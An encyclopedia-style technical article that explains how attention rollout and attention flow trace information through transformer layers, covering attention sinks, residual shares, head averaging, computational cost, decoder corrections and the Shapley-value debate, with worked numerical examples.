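# Attention rollout, attention flow and multi-hop attention measures in transformers

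## Attention weights and the graph formed by stacked layers

Attention rollout, attention flow and multi-hop attention measures estimate how information travels between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They start from attention weights, which set how much each word draws on every other word in one layer. Because a transformer has many layers, information can also travel between two words indirectly, through a third word that receives it in one layer and passes it on in the next. The measures treat the stacked layers as a graph and add up these indirect routes.

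Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout and attention flow because people were already using attention weights to explain what models did, but the upper layers' weights were of little use for this. Other measures apply the same idea inside a single component of one layer, and people use them more to study the state of the model than to study any particular text.

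### How one layer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every vector. A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. The original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers.

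Attention is the one step in which positions exchange anything. From each hidden state a layer computes three more vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may read, and divides these scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key vector. The softmax function then turns scores into weights, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Finally the layer adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V:

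A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k),  output = AV

In the attention matrix A, row i holds token i's attention weights over all tokens, and column j holds every token's weight on token j. Suppose a token's scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights sum to 1 because softmax divides by the total, and none is negative because exponentials are always positive. A matrix whose rows all have these properties is called row-stochastic. The product of two row-stochastic matrices is also row-stochastic, and rollout depends on this fact. Column sums can differ from 1. If every token in a 100-token text attends almost exclusively to the same token, that token's column sums to nearly 100.

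A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and each calculation is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, so a six-layer stack produces 48 attention matrices for a single input. These matrices change with each input because the weights depend on the text.

The layer combines the heads' outputs and adds the result to the incoming hidden state. This addition, called the residual connection, preserves a token's old state through each layer unless something cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum as a "residual stream", which every layer reads from and adds to. A feed-forward block follows, with its own residual connection. It applies two linear maps with a non-linear function between them to each position separately, so it changes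 what a position holds without moving anything between positions. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors to keep their size under control. The original design normalised after each addition, whereas most large language models now normalise the input to each block.

### The causal mask and the attention sink

In an encoder such as BERT, a Google language model studied in much of this research, every token attends to every other token, earlier or later. Decoders, which generate text, predict each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, making the corresponding weights exactly zero. The attention matrix then has zeros everywhere above its diagonal. Its first row is a 1 followed by zeros, because the first token can attend only to itself.

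This makes the first token unusual. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains in graph terms that every later position can attend to the first token, which receives nothing from other tokens through attention.

The first token also tends to become an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on very long texts with little memory. When they limited Llama-2-13B's attention to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the book along with the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

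They explain this by the requirement that each row of attention weights sum to 1. A head must distribute that full weight even when no token is useful to it, and early tokens can receive the excess because nearly every later token can attend to them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) supports the role of normalisation in this explanation. They trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid function in place of softmax and no normalisation, and no sinks appeared.

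In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a token a sink only if it receives heavy attention and carries little information. They also find sinks in encoders, where they are usually structural markers such as the separator that BERT places between sentences.

Some designers have tried giving heads an explicit place to put surplus attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing a learnable sink like the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, an extra entry that takes a share of each row but doesn't correspond to any token. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than 1, so the matrix is row-stochastic only if the extra entry is included. The learnable sink absorbed most of the surplus in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the learnable sink out.

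### Building the attention graph

Abnar and Zuidema's graph has one node for each position at each layer, plus a bottom row of nodes for the input tokens. Edges run from each node to the nodes in the layer below, and the edge from position i to position j has the attention weight A_ij. Each edge points from the position that attends to the position it attends to, so information moves in the opposite direction, up the graph. Because all edges point down, the graph has no loops.

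Each layer has many attention heads, but the graph has only one weight per edge. For simplicity, Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads in each layer, though one can also follow heads separately.

The residual connection needs an edge too, from each position to the same position one layer down. If H stands for the hidden states entering a layer and W for the averaged attention matrix, then in this simplified picture the states leaving it are H + WH, or (W + I)H, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I sum to 2. Halving everything restores the sum of 1:

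A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The residual share is the fraction credited to a token's own previous state, here one half. This value comes from the algebra of the simplified picture, not from measurements of a model. When a token also attends to itself, the attention edge and the residual edge join the same two nodes, and the formula combines them into one diagonal entry.

A path is a chain of edges from an upper node down to a lower one, and a hop is one step along an attention edge. Indirect attention mass is the weight that reaches a token through two or more hops. In single-head measures, hops come from repeatedly multiplying one matrix by itself instead of moving between layers.

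This example uses the phrase "the key to the cabinets" and a sixth token from which the model produces its answer. The weights below are invented, for a stack of two layers.

| Reader | the | key | to | the | cabinets | answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 5 ("cabinets"), layer 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Answer token, layer 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

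The second row gives position 5, "cabinets", a weight of 0.70, but that weight doesn't all trace back to the word "cabinets", because position 5 attended mostly to "key" in layer 1. If we ignore the residual connection for now, multiplying the weights along each path through position 5 gives 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 for "key" and 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 for "cabinets".

Adding the residual edges halves the answer token's weight on position 5 to 0.35. Position 5's weight on "key" halves to 0.30, and its weight on "cabinets" becomes 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. Through position 5, "key" now gets 0.105 and "cabinets" gets 0.21, so the residual edges have reversed the order of the two words on these paths. All of the 0.105 comes from two attention hops. Of the 0.21, 0.175 comes from one attention hop followed by a residual edge, and only 0.035 comes from two attention hops.

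Paths through two layers are easy to trace by hand, but with six positions and six layers, 7,776 different paths connect the top node of the answer token to any one input word. A causal mask removes most of these paths and leaves more to early tokens than to late ones. In a decoder of the same size, 252 paths lead from the last position down to the first token, and only one leads to the last position's own token. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested their methods on encoders, warned that both rollout and flow would favour early tokens in a decoder unless the user corrects for how many positions each token can attend to.

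### Why one layer's map misleads

The phrase about the cabinets comes from an experiment by Abnar and Zuidema, who trained a small encoder, with six layers of eight heads, to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The subject, "key", determines the answer, and "cabinets" is a distractor with the opposite number. The model was right 96% of the time, so it must usually have been using the subject. Yet its attention weights differed clearly between words only in the first couple of layers and were almost uniform above the third. Someone who looked only at the top layer would conclude that every word had contributed about equally.

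The lower layers contained an indirect path from "key" to the answer token. In layer 1, the position of the missing verb attended mostly to "key", and in layer 3, the answer token attended mostly to the verb's position. Neither attention map shows this connection by itself.

Upper layers attend to hidden states, each of which is already a mixture of many input tokens, so attending to position 5 is not the same as attending to word 5. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) calls these interactions between tokens "context mixing" and classes rollout among the methods that try to correct raw attention for it.

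*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much BERT mixes information between tokens, using gradients to measure how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input token. After the first layer, the median contribution of a position's own input token to its hidden state was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

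However, in the same experiments, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search still recovered 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's hidden states. The sequences averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. When Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) counted the residual connection and layer normalisation in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, they likewise found less mixing in BERT than earlier work had suggested. The position label on an upper-layer map is therefore informative but can mislead. Word 5 is usually the biggest single contributor to position 5, but Brunner and colleagues estimate that most of the influence on that position comes from other words.

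### Two questions about the same graph

People use these graphs to answer two questions. One is which input tokens mattered for a given output. The answer is a score for each token in one text, which can be checked directly by altering the text. Abnar and Zuidema did this by replacing each token in turn with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

Other measures describe the condition of a head or a layer. They give one number for each component, usually an average over many texts, and deleting words does not check that number. Gu and colleagues, for example, compute a sink score for each head by averaging the attention that goes to the first token, and they count the head as having a sink if the score exceeds 0.3. By that count, 99% of the heads in the base version of Llama 3 8B have one.

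The attention sink, a high score on a contentless first token, shows why the questions should be kept separate. Someone asking which words mattered should remove it as an error, but someone asking whether a head has degenerated into a fixed pattern may be looking for it.

### What the graph leaves out

An attention weight records where a head reads from. The information the head moves also depends on the value vectors and the output matrix, and Elhage and colleagues show that this part of the computation is separable from the choice of where to read. The graph represents only where heads read, so its edge weights do not reflect differences between value vectors. For instance, Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens.

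The graph omits the feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation, and averaging the heads discards the differences between them. The graph also treats the attention weights as given, although earlier layers help determine the queries and keys that produce later weights. One token can therefore influence an output by changing which tokens another token attends to. The graph ends at the last hidden state, before the final step that produces a prediction. Several later methods restore some of these parts.

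Attention graphs represent newer architectures even less accurately. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines designs in which a gate can shut off a head's output regardless of its attention weights, and in which three out of four layers use a fixed-size running state instead of softmax attention, so they have no softmax attention matrix from which to draw edges. Some of the designs also replace the plain residual sum with a learned weighting over the outputs of earlier blocks, which a residual edge connecting only neighbouring layers cannot represent.

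## How attention rollout multiplies the layers

Attention rollout reduces the attention graph to one table, with a row for each position in the top layer and a column for each input token. Each entry is the share of the position's final state that the method attributes to the token. The calculation needs only the attention weights from one run of the model.

### The procedure

Abnar and Zuidema build the table in three steps:

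1. For each layer l, take the edge weights of the attention graph, A_l = 0.5W_l + 0.5I, where W_l is the average of the heads' matrices.
2. Set R_1 = A_1, then work upwards with R_l = A_l R_{l−1}. After L layers this gives R_L = A_L A_{L−1} … A_2 A_1.
3. Read the row for the position that produces the output.

In a classifier, that position usually belongs to the classification token, an extra token whose last hidden state feeds the classifier. When BERT fills in a blank, that position is the blank itself, and in a text generator it is the last position.

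The order of multiplication matters, and the top layer goes on the left because its rows hold the weights that each output position gives to positions in the layer below. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, put layer 1 on the left, but they number the layers from the output backwards, so their layer 1 is the top layer. They also use W + I without halving it, so each row sums to 2, and each row of the product over L layers sums to 2^L. This multiplies every entry by the same factor (4,096 for twelve layers), so the relative scores stay the same.

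### Why multiplication adds up the paths

For two layers, the rule for multiplying matrices gives:

(A_2A_1)_ij = Σ_k (A_2)_ik (A_1)_kj

Each term in the sum is the product of the two edge weights along one path, from position i at the top through position k to token j. Because k runs over every position, the sum includes every path exactly once.

The same reasoning extends to a third layer. Every path down from the top starts with an edge to some position k, and entry (k, j) of A_2A_1 holds the total for all paths from k to j. Multiplying that total by the weight of the first edge and summing over k is another matrix multiplication, which gives A_3A_2A_1. The same step works for any number of layers. With n tokens and L layers, each entry sums over n^(L−1) paths, but there is no need to list them because each multiplication reuses the totals from the layers below.

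The rows of the product still sum to 1. Summing row i over all tokens j gives Σ_k (A_2)_ik × Σ_j (A_1)_kj. The inner sum is 1 for every k, so the total is Σ_k (A_2)_ik, which is also 1.

The rollout score of token j is therefore also the probability that a random walk from the output position ends at j, if the walk steps down one layer at a time and chooses each edge with a probability equal to its weight. Interpreting the score as the share of information that came from token j requires assuming that token identities combine linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema state this assumption openly. Chefer and colleagues dispute it because attention layers combine non-linearly, and they report that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

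### A worked example

This example has three tokens and two layers, with the residual connection already added. The layer-1 rows are [0.9, 0.1, 0], [0.3, 0.6, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8]. The layer-2 row for token 3, the only one needed, is [0.05, 0.4, 0.55]. The table lists every path from token 3's top position.

| Path | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 (0.05) | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0 |
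| Through position 2 (0.40) | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| Through position 3 (0.55) | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.440 |
| Rollout score | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Before the residual adjustment, token 3's layer-2 attention was [0.1, 0.8, 0.1], so token 2 looked eight times as important as token 1. Rollout narrows the gap, giving token 2 a score of 0.30 and token 1 a score of 0.22. More than half of token 1's score (0.12) comes through position 2, because token 3 attended mostly to position 2 in layer 2, and position 2 had attended mostly to token 1 in layer 1, with a raw weight of 0.6. Another 0.055 comes through position 3, which took in a little of token 1 in layer 1 and kept most of it in layer 2. The remaining 0.045 comes through position 1 and is the only part that depends on token 3's raw layer-2 weight of 0.1 on that position.

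Token 3's own score rises from 0.1 to 0.48, largely because of the residual edges. The path that follows a residual edge in both layers uses no attention and contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### The fixed residual share

Multiplying out the two layers shows how much depends on the choice of one half:

A_2A_1 = 0.25W_2W_1 + 0.25W_2 + 0.25W_1 + 0.25I

The rows of each of the four matrices on the right sum to 1, so paths with two attention hops carry exactly a quarter of each row's weight in any two-layer model, regardless of the text or what the model has learned. The attention weights affect only how that quarter is distributed among tokens, because the residual share fixes its size.

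If the residual share is s instead of one half, the weights on the four terms become (1 − s)² for W_2W_1, s(1 − s) for each of W_2 and W_1, and s² for I. Applied to the same three tokens, this gives quite different results:

| Residual share | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

Without a residual connection, token 1 is the most important of the three. It falls behind token 2 once the residual share exceeds about 0.35, and at one half it is the least important. So even the ranking can depend on a share that nobody measured. Abnar and Zuidema tested only one half, which they applied to every layer and position. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT mixes tokens less than earlier work had suggested, so one half may be too low for that model.

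### What averaging the heads hides

Suppose two heads give one position the following weights over three tokens. The last three rows show ways to combine the heads, with the maximum and minimum each rescaled to sum to 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
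| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two identical heads, each with weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, would have the same average and therefore the same rollout. The difference matters when one head has more effect than the other. If head 2 adds almost nothing to the hidden state, about 80% of what the position reads comes from token 1, but the averaged row gives 40%.

The maximum keeps a token that any head picks out, while the minimum keeps only what all heads have in common. Here the minimum removes token 1 altogether, although that token received the largest single weight. Gildenblat's *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* (2020), a code library for applying rollout to images, offers all three options. Its documentation recommends the minimum, or the maximum with weak weights removed, as working better in practice than the average. It supports this with example pictures but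 no measurements.

Switching to the maximum or minimum can also change the residual share by accident. Before rescaling, the maximum row above sums to 1.8 and the minimum row to 0.2. If the user adds the identity matrix first and rescales afterwards, the residual edge makes up 36% (1/2.8) of the row under the maximum and 83% (1/1.2) under the minimum. Part of the difference between the two maps may then come from the residual edges rather than the heads.

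Other methods average the heads with unequal weights. *GMAR* (2025) sets the weights using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each head. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) applies rollout to language models that also take in video, and gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the visual tokens.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) carries each head through the rollout separately, because averaging a head that has a strong pattern with flat ones dilutes the pattern. It then uses the mean and standard deviation of each head's map to suppress values close to that map's mean, and adds up the filtered maps. However, each layer of the model merges its heads' outputs into one hidden state, which all the heads of the next layer read. Head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next, so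 a product that pairs heads by number follows an arbitrary selection of the available paths.

Abnar and Zuidema's own version for single heads avoids this problem. To study head k in layer i, they multiply that head's matrix by the ordinary rollout of all the layers below, which combines the heads in each layer. The result shows which input tokens head k draws on, without the assumption that the lower heads work in isolation.

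### How several heads carry a signal together

Averaging hides differences between heads, but it still counts the paths that pass from one head to another. Multiplying out the averaged matrices gives one product for each way of choosing one head per layer, and rollout is the average of all these products. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has about 8.9 trillion of them.

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2025), in *Beyond Parallelism*, analyses such cross-head paths. The simplest example has three tokens, u, v and a final one. Head 1 carries information from u to v, and head 2 carries it from v to the final token. A token that reads from another splits its weight equally between that token and itself. Applying either head twice carries nothing from u to the final token, but applying a mixture of the two twice carries a weight of β₁β₂/4, where β₁ and β₂ are the heads' shares of the mixture. With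 equal shares, the weight is 1/16. A rollout that followed each head separately would give u a score of zero.

The example applies the same layer's mixed matrix twice, but rollout multiplies the matrices of different layers. In a real transformer, the heads of one layer run in parallel, so the route from u to the final token would need two layers, with head 1's pattern in the lower layer and head 2's in the upper layer.

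In a second example, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde finds, for each token, the largest weight with which its signal reaches the final token after any number of steps, and then takes the lowest of these values across all tokens. This minimum is 0.375 for either of two heads alone and 0.5 for an equal mixture, so the mixture does better than either head. However, one head carries information from u to v and the other from v to u. A causal mask cannot permit both, so the example cannot occur in decoders, which are the paper's intended subject.

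The paper also derives an upper limit on the number of steps information needs to reach the final token. The limit is roughly 2N/p, where N is the greatest number of forward moves required and p is the probability of moving forward at each step. For a mixture, p is the weighted average of the heads' probabilities, so the limit is never lower than the fastest head's. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde concludes that a mixture cannot be faster than its fastest head, but comparing upper limits doesn't prove this. In the first example, the mixture carries a signal from u to the final token, which neither head can do alone.

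Cross-head paths can matter in trained models, but a mixture of heads does not reliably carry signals better than the best single head. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde trained small four-layer decoders to copy a random sequence of 100 tokens or to shift it by one place, and weighted each head by the size of its part of the output matrix. With eight heads, the mixture preserved the weakest signal in the first three layers better than the best single head on the shifting task (0.72% against 0.49% in layer 2), but worse on the copying task (0.37% against 0.43% in layer 2).

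### Dropping weak edges

Gildenblat's library can also delete the weakest attention weights in every layer before multiplying. The user sets the fraction of weights to remove, called the discard ratio. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used the library with a discard ratio of 0.8 to make its maps crisper and easier to interpret.

Deleting weak edges makes the map crisper but not necessarily more accurate, because weak edges can add up. In the three-token example, deleting every edge with a weight of 0.1 or less lowers token 1's score from 0.22 to 0.12, a loss of 45%. Token 2 loses 20% and token 3 about 8%. Token 1 loses the most because much of its score came from several small contributions, which rollout is meant to collect.

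### What rollout costs

Abnar and Zuidema say rollout takes O(d·n²) operations for d layers and n tokens, which is correct for a single row. One starts with the output position's row in the top layer and multiplies it by the matrix of each layer below in turn, which takes n² multiplications per layer. The result is the same as multiplying upwards from layer 1 because matrix multiplication is associative.

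The full table takes more computation than one row. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, so the total is O(d·n³). For a twelve-layer image model with 197 tokens, one row takes about 427,000 multiplications and the full table about 84 million. A modern computer can easily do either, but the difference grows with input length because the full table always takes n times as many multiplications as one row.

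Software often computes the full table even when the user needs only one row. The rollout code in PyHealth, an open-source library for models of health records, starts from an identity matrix, multiplies by each layer's full matrix from the bottom up, and keeps only the row of the classification token. Storing the attention weights is also a problem for long texts. At 100,000 tokens, a single attention matrix has ten billion entries, and rollout needs one matrix, averaged over the heads, from every layer.

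### Rollout in image, health-record and language models

Researchers later extended rollout from language to vision (Karim and Wildes, 2023, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*). A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. The classification token's row in the rollout matrix gives one score per patch, and laying these scores over the image produces a heat map.

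Some developers use rollout scores in training. *SWAM* (2026) speeds up the image model DeiT-Small by merging patches in stages, from 196 to 130, 110 and finally 100. A small added module estimates which patches are important, and the model mostly merges the others. At the first merging stage, the module learns from rollout scores, so errors in rollout can affect what the model computes as well as the picture a user sees.

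Standard rollout needs a fixed set of tokens and an output position whose row can be read. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied it to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin-Tiny, which restricts attention to local windows. Swin-Tiny averages over all positions instead of using a classification token, and its window matrices do not describe paths across the whole image.

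In PyHealth's models of patient records, a token can stand for a diagnosis, a procedure or a whole hospital visit. The library runs a separate rollout for each type of data, and the scores within each type sum to 1. A diagnosis and a procedure that both score 0.3 therefore did not necessarily matter equally to the prediction. When a token stands for a visit with several medical codes, every code receives the visit's score, so rollout can't identify which of them was important.

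In language models, the row to read depends on the question. Abnar and Zuidema gave BERT sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "Mary convinced John of ___ love", and read the blank's row to see which name it attended to. *Decomposed Attention Fusion* similarly traces a language model's output back to the visual tokens to find an object in a video from the user's description.

### The same map for every class

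Rollout gives one map per input, regardless of which class the user asks about. Chefer and colleagues point out that this follows from the formula, which contains only attention matrices. The model computes these matrices before the classifier scores the classes, so the choice of class does not affect them. PyHealth's function accepts a target class for compatibility with other methods but ignores it.

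If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". Likewise, the map for BERT's missing pronoun is the same for "his" as for "her". Such a map can show what reached the classifier, but not why one class beat another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* therefore goes too far when it describes the scores as a property of the decision itself, on the grounds that they come from the same run of the model that produced the prediction.

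Rollout also has no negative scores, so, as Chefer and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, and contributions that should cancel out add up instead. An image patch that made the model less confident in "dog" can be as bright on the map as one that made it more confident.

Gildenblat and Chefer et al. both use gradients to make the map depend on the chosen class. Gildenblat multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class's score and discards negative results before averaging the heads. Chefer et al. also multiply by a relevance score that they trace back through the network from the chosen class. Both methods require a backward pass through the model as well as its attention weights.

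## How attention flow uses maximum flow, and the dispute over Shapley values

Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout, including its residual edges, but treats each weight as a capacity (the most an edge can carry) instead of a share of information. A token's score is the most the graph could carry between that token and the output position if no other token used the graph. With only one layer, the two methods give the same scores because a single edge connects each token to the output position.

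### Capacity, flow and cut

The maximum flow problem dates from the 1950s, when researchers wanted to know how much traffic a rail network could carry. A flow assigns an amount to every edge of a graph and must obey two rules:

- **Capacity:** the amount on an edge cannot exceed the edge's capacity.
- **Conservation:** every node except the source and the target sends out exactly as much as it receives.

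The value of a flow is the total that leaves the source, and a maximum flow is one with the highest possible value. Abnar and Zuidema take the output position as the source and one input token as the target. They compute the maximum flow for each input token and use its value as the token's score.

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from source to target. Its capacity is the sum of its edges' capacities. All flow to the target must cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of the smallest cut. The maximum flow equals that capacity, by the max-flow min-cut theorem. A token's score is therefore the capacity of the smallest cut between it and the output.

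### The three-token example again

In the three-token example used for rollout, the output position has edges with capacities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 to the three middle positions. A path can carry only as much as its smallest edge capacity, so the path through position 2 to token 1, with capacities of 0.4 and 0.3, carries 0.3.

| Path | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 | min(0.05, 0.9) = 0.05 | min(0.05, 0.1) = 0.05 | min(0.05, 0) = 0 |
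| Through position 2 | min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.30 | min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.40 | min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| Through position 3 | min(0.55, 0.1) = 0.10 | min(0.55, 0.1) = 0.10 | min(0.55, 0.8) = 0.55 |
| Flow score | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Rollout score | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The smallest cut for token 1 consists of the edges that limit its three paths. Their capacities are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1, which also add up to 0.45.

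Adding up the paths works here because, with two layers, no two paths to the same token share an edge. In deeper graphs, paths can share edges. Suppose the output position has an edge with capacity 0.2 to another position, from which two routes, each with capacity 0.5, lead to the same token. The smallest capacity along each path is 0.2, so adding the paths gives 0.4. But the total flow is only 0.2, because both paths use the first edge. Deeper graphs therefore require a maximum flow algorithm.

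The flow scores add up to 1.65 because each token's calculation starts with an empty graph. The edge to position 2 has a capacity of 0.4, but the three calculations use 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 of it, for a total of 0.8. Flow scores are therefore not shares of a whole. Dividing them by their total gives 0.27, 0.33 and 0.39, a more even distribution than rollout gives.

Flow scores are more even than rollout scores because flow takes the minimum weight along a path, while rollout multiplies the weights. A path of six edges with weights of 0.5 contributes 0.016 to a rollout score, but it can carry a flow of 0.5. Flow depends only on the bottleneck, so position 1's weight of 0.9 on token 1 could fall to 0.05 without changing token 1's flow score. The edges leaving the output position have a total capacity of 1, so no token can score more than 1, but many tokens can score close to 1 at the same time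 if the graph has enough routes.

Abnar and Zuidema saw this evenness in their model for predicting verb number. For a sentence beginning "the article on", both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to the distractor, "systems". Flow tended to identify a set of important tokens without distinguishing sharply between them. They call rollout the stricter method, but argue that strictness helps little when both methods depend on so many simplifying assumptions.

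### What flow costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of attention flow as O(d²n⁴) for d layers and n tokens. The graph has about d × n² edges, so the bound is the square of the number of edges. For the twelve-layer image model with 197 tokens, the square is about 217 billion, compared with the 427,000 multiplications that rollout needs for one row. The bound describes how the worst case grows and doesn't count actual operations. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the bound by 16.

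The difference in running time is modest on short texts. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) measured 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.30 seconds for their version of flow on a ten-word sentence.

Maximum flow is slow to compute for large models with long inputs, so *FlowPrune* describes a method that first deletes weak edges and layers that contribute little. Its abstract reports close agreement with full attention flow on the language model LLaMA and on LLaVA, which also takes images. The min-cut theorem explains why deleting weak edges is fairly safe. Deleting an edge lowers the capacity of any cut by at most that edge's capacity, so deleting edges with a combined capacity of 0.01 can lower a token's score by at most 0.01.

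### Flow in decoders and translation models

Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, measured attention flow between a decoder and the text it was translating. Their models for translating between English and Chinese sometimes dropped a negation such as "not", and they wanted to know whether information about the word had failed to reach the decoder. The average flow to negation words was between 0.70 and 0.91, depending on the layer and the direction of translation. From English to Chinese, dropped negation words had slightly higher flow than correctly translated ones. The correlation between flow and correct translation was never stronger than 0.15.

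Tang and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the negation had reached the decoder. Maximum flow can't establish this, because it measures how much the edges could carry, not how much they did. The weak correlations do show that flow scores were of little use for detecting dropped negations in these models.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the construction for all the main types of transformer. In a decoder, the graph leaves out the edges that the causal mask forbids, and the flow runs between an input token and the last position's final state. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder's final states connect to every decoder layer, and the capacities of these edges are the weights of the decoder's attention to the source text.

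Metzger and colleagues also wanted to correct the bias that the causal mask creates between positions. They required that every token score c if every permitted edge had the same capacity c. Without a correction, a token at position m in a model with at least two layers has a maximum flow of (p − m + 1)c to an output at position p. In a six-token text, the first token would score 6c and the last token c.

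Dividing by p − m + 1 would meet the requirement. The paper instead gives the divisor as 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens and n is the position of the token to predict. The two m's cancel, so the divisor is the same for every input token and cannot remove the advantage of early tokens. The formula may contain a misprint.

Metzger and colleagues examined two decoders, GPT-2 and the chatbot DialoGPT, and found that the first token had the highest flow in both, whatever the text. They suggested that DialoGPT might have learned this from Reddit conversations, many of which consist of very short messages. Attention sinks are a simpler explanation, and an uncorrected advantage for early positions would add to the effect. Other changes in flow were easier to relate to the text. After the prompt "My name is John, my profession is", the flow in GPT-2 shifted heavily towards "profession"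 when the model predicted "doctor". The calculation took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer.

Another of their examples shows that flow can miss the token that changes an answer. RoBERTa, an encoder trained to classify sentiment, gave "John is a good killer." an 89% probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji reduced this to 10% and made "positive" the most likely class. Yet when flow was averaged over the heads, "killer" still had the highest flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji had little. Some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, which suggests that averaging hid their contribution.

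Metzger and colleagues warn that flow values have no absolute meaning and that users should not compare them across architectures. For example, in each layer of their encoder-decoder graph, a decoder position has one set of weights over earlier output tokens and another over the source text. Each set sums to 1, so up to 2 units of flow can enter a decoder position, compared with 1 for an encoder position.

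### What a Shapley value is

Much of the later debate about attention flow concerns whether its scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what players earn by cooperating. A game consists of a set of players and a function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that each coalition S of players would earn by itself. The empty coalition earns zero. To explain a model, one can treat the input tokens as players and some property of the model's prediction as the payoff.

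A player's Shapley value is its average contribution as the players join one at a time, taken over all possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P_i ∪ {i}) − v(P_i)]

Here R runs over the n! orders of the players, and P_i is the set of players who join before i in that order. Shapley values are the only allocation that satisfies four conditions for every game:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the payoff of the full set of players.
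- **Symmetry:** two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Null player:** a player who never changes the payoff gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

For example, suppose either of two words is enough for a model to answer correctly, and the payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Removing one word doesn't change the payoff, so a method that removes one word at a time scores both at zero. Each word contributes 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is one half.

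Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the payoff of every coalition. A text of 20 tokens has more than a million coalitions, and each needs a separate run of the model, so researchers normally estimate the values from random samples.

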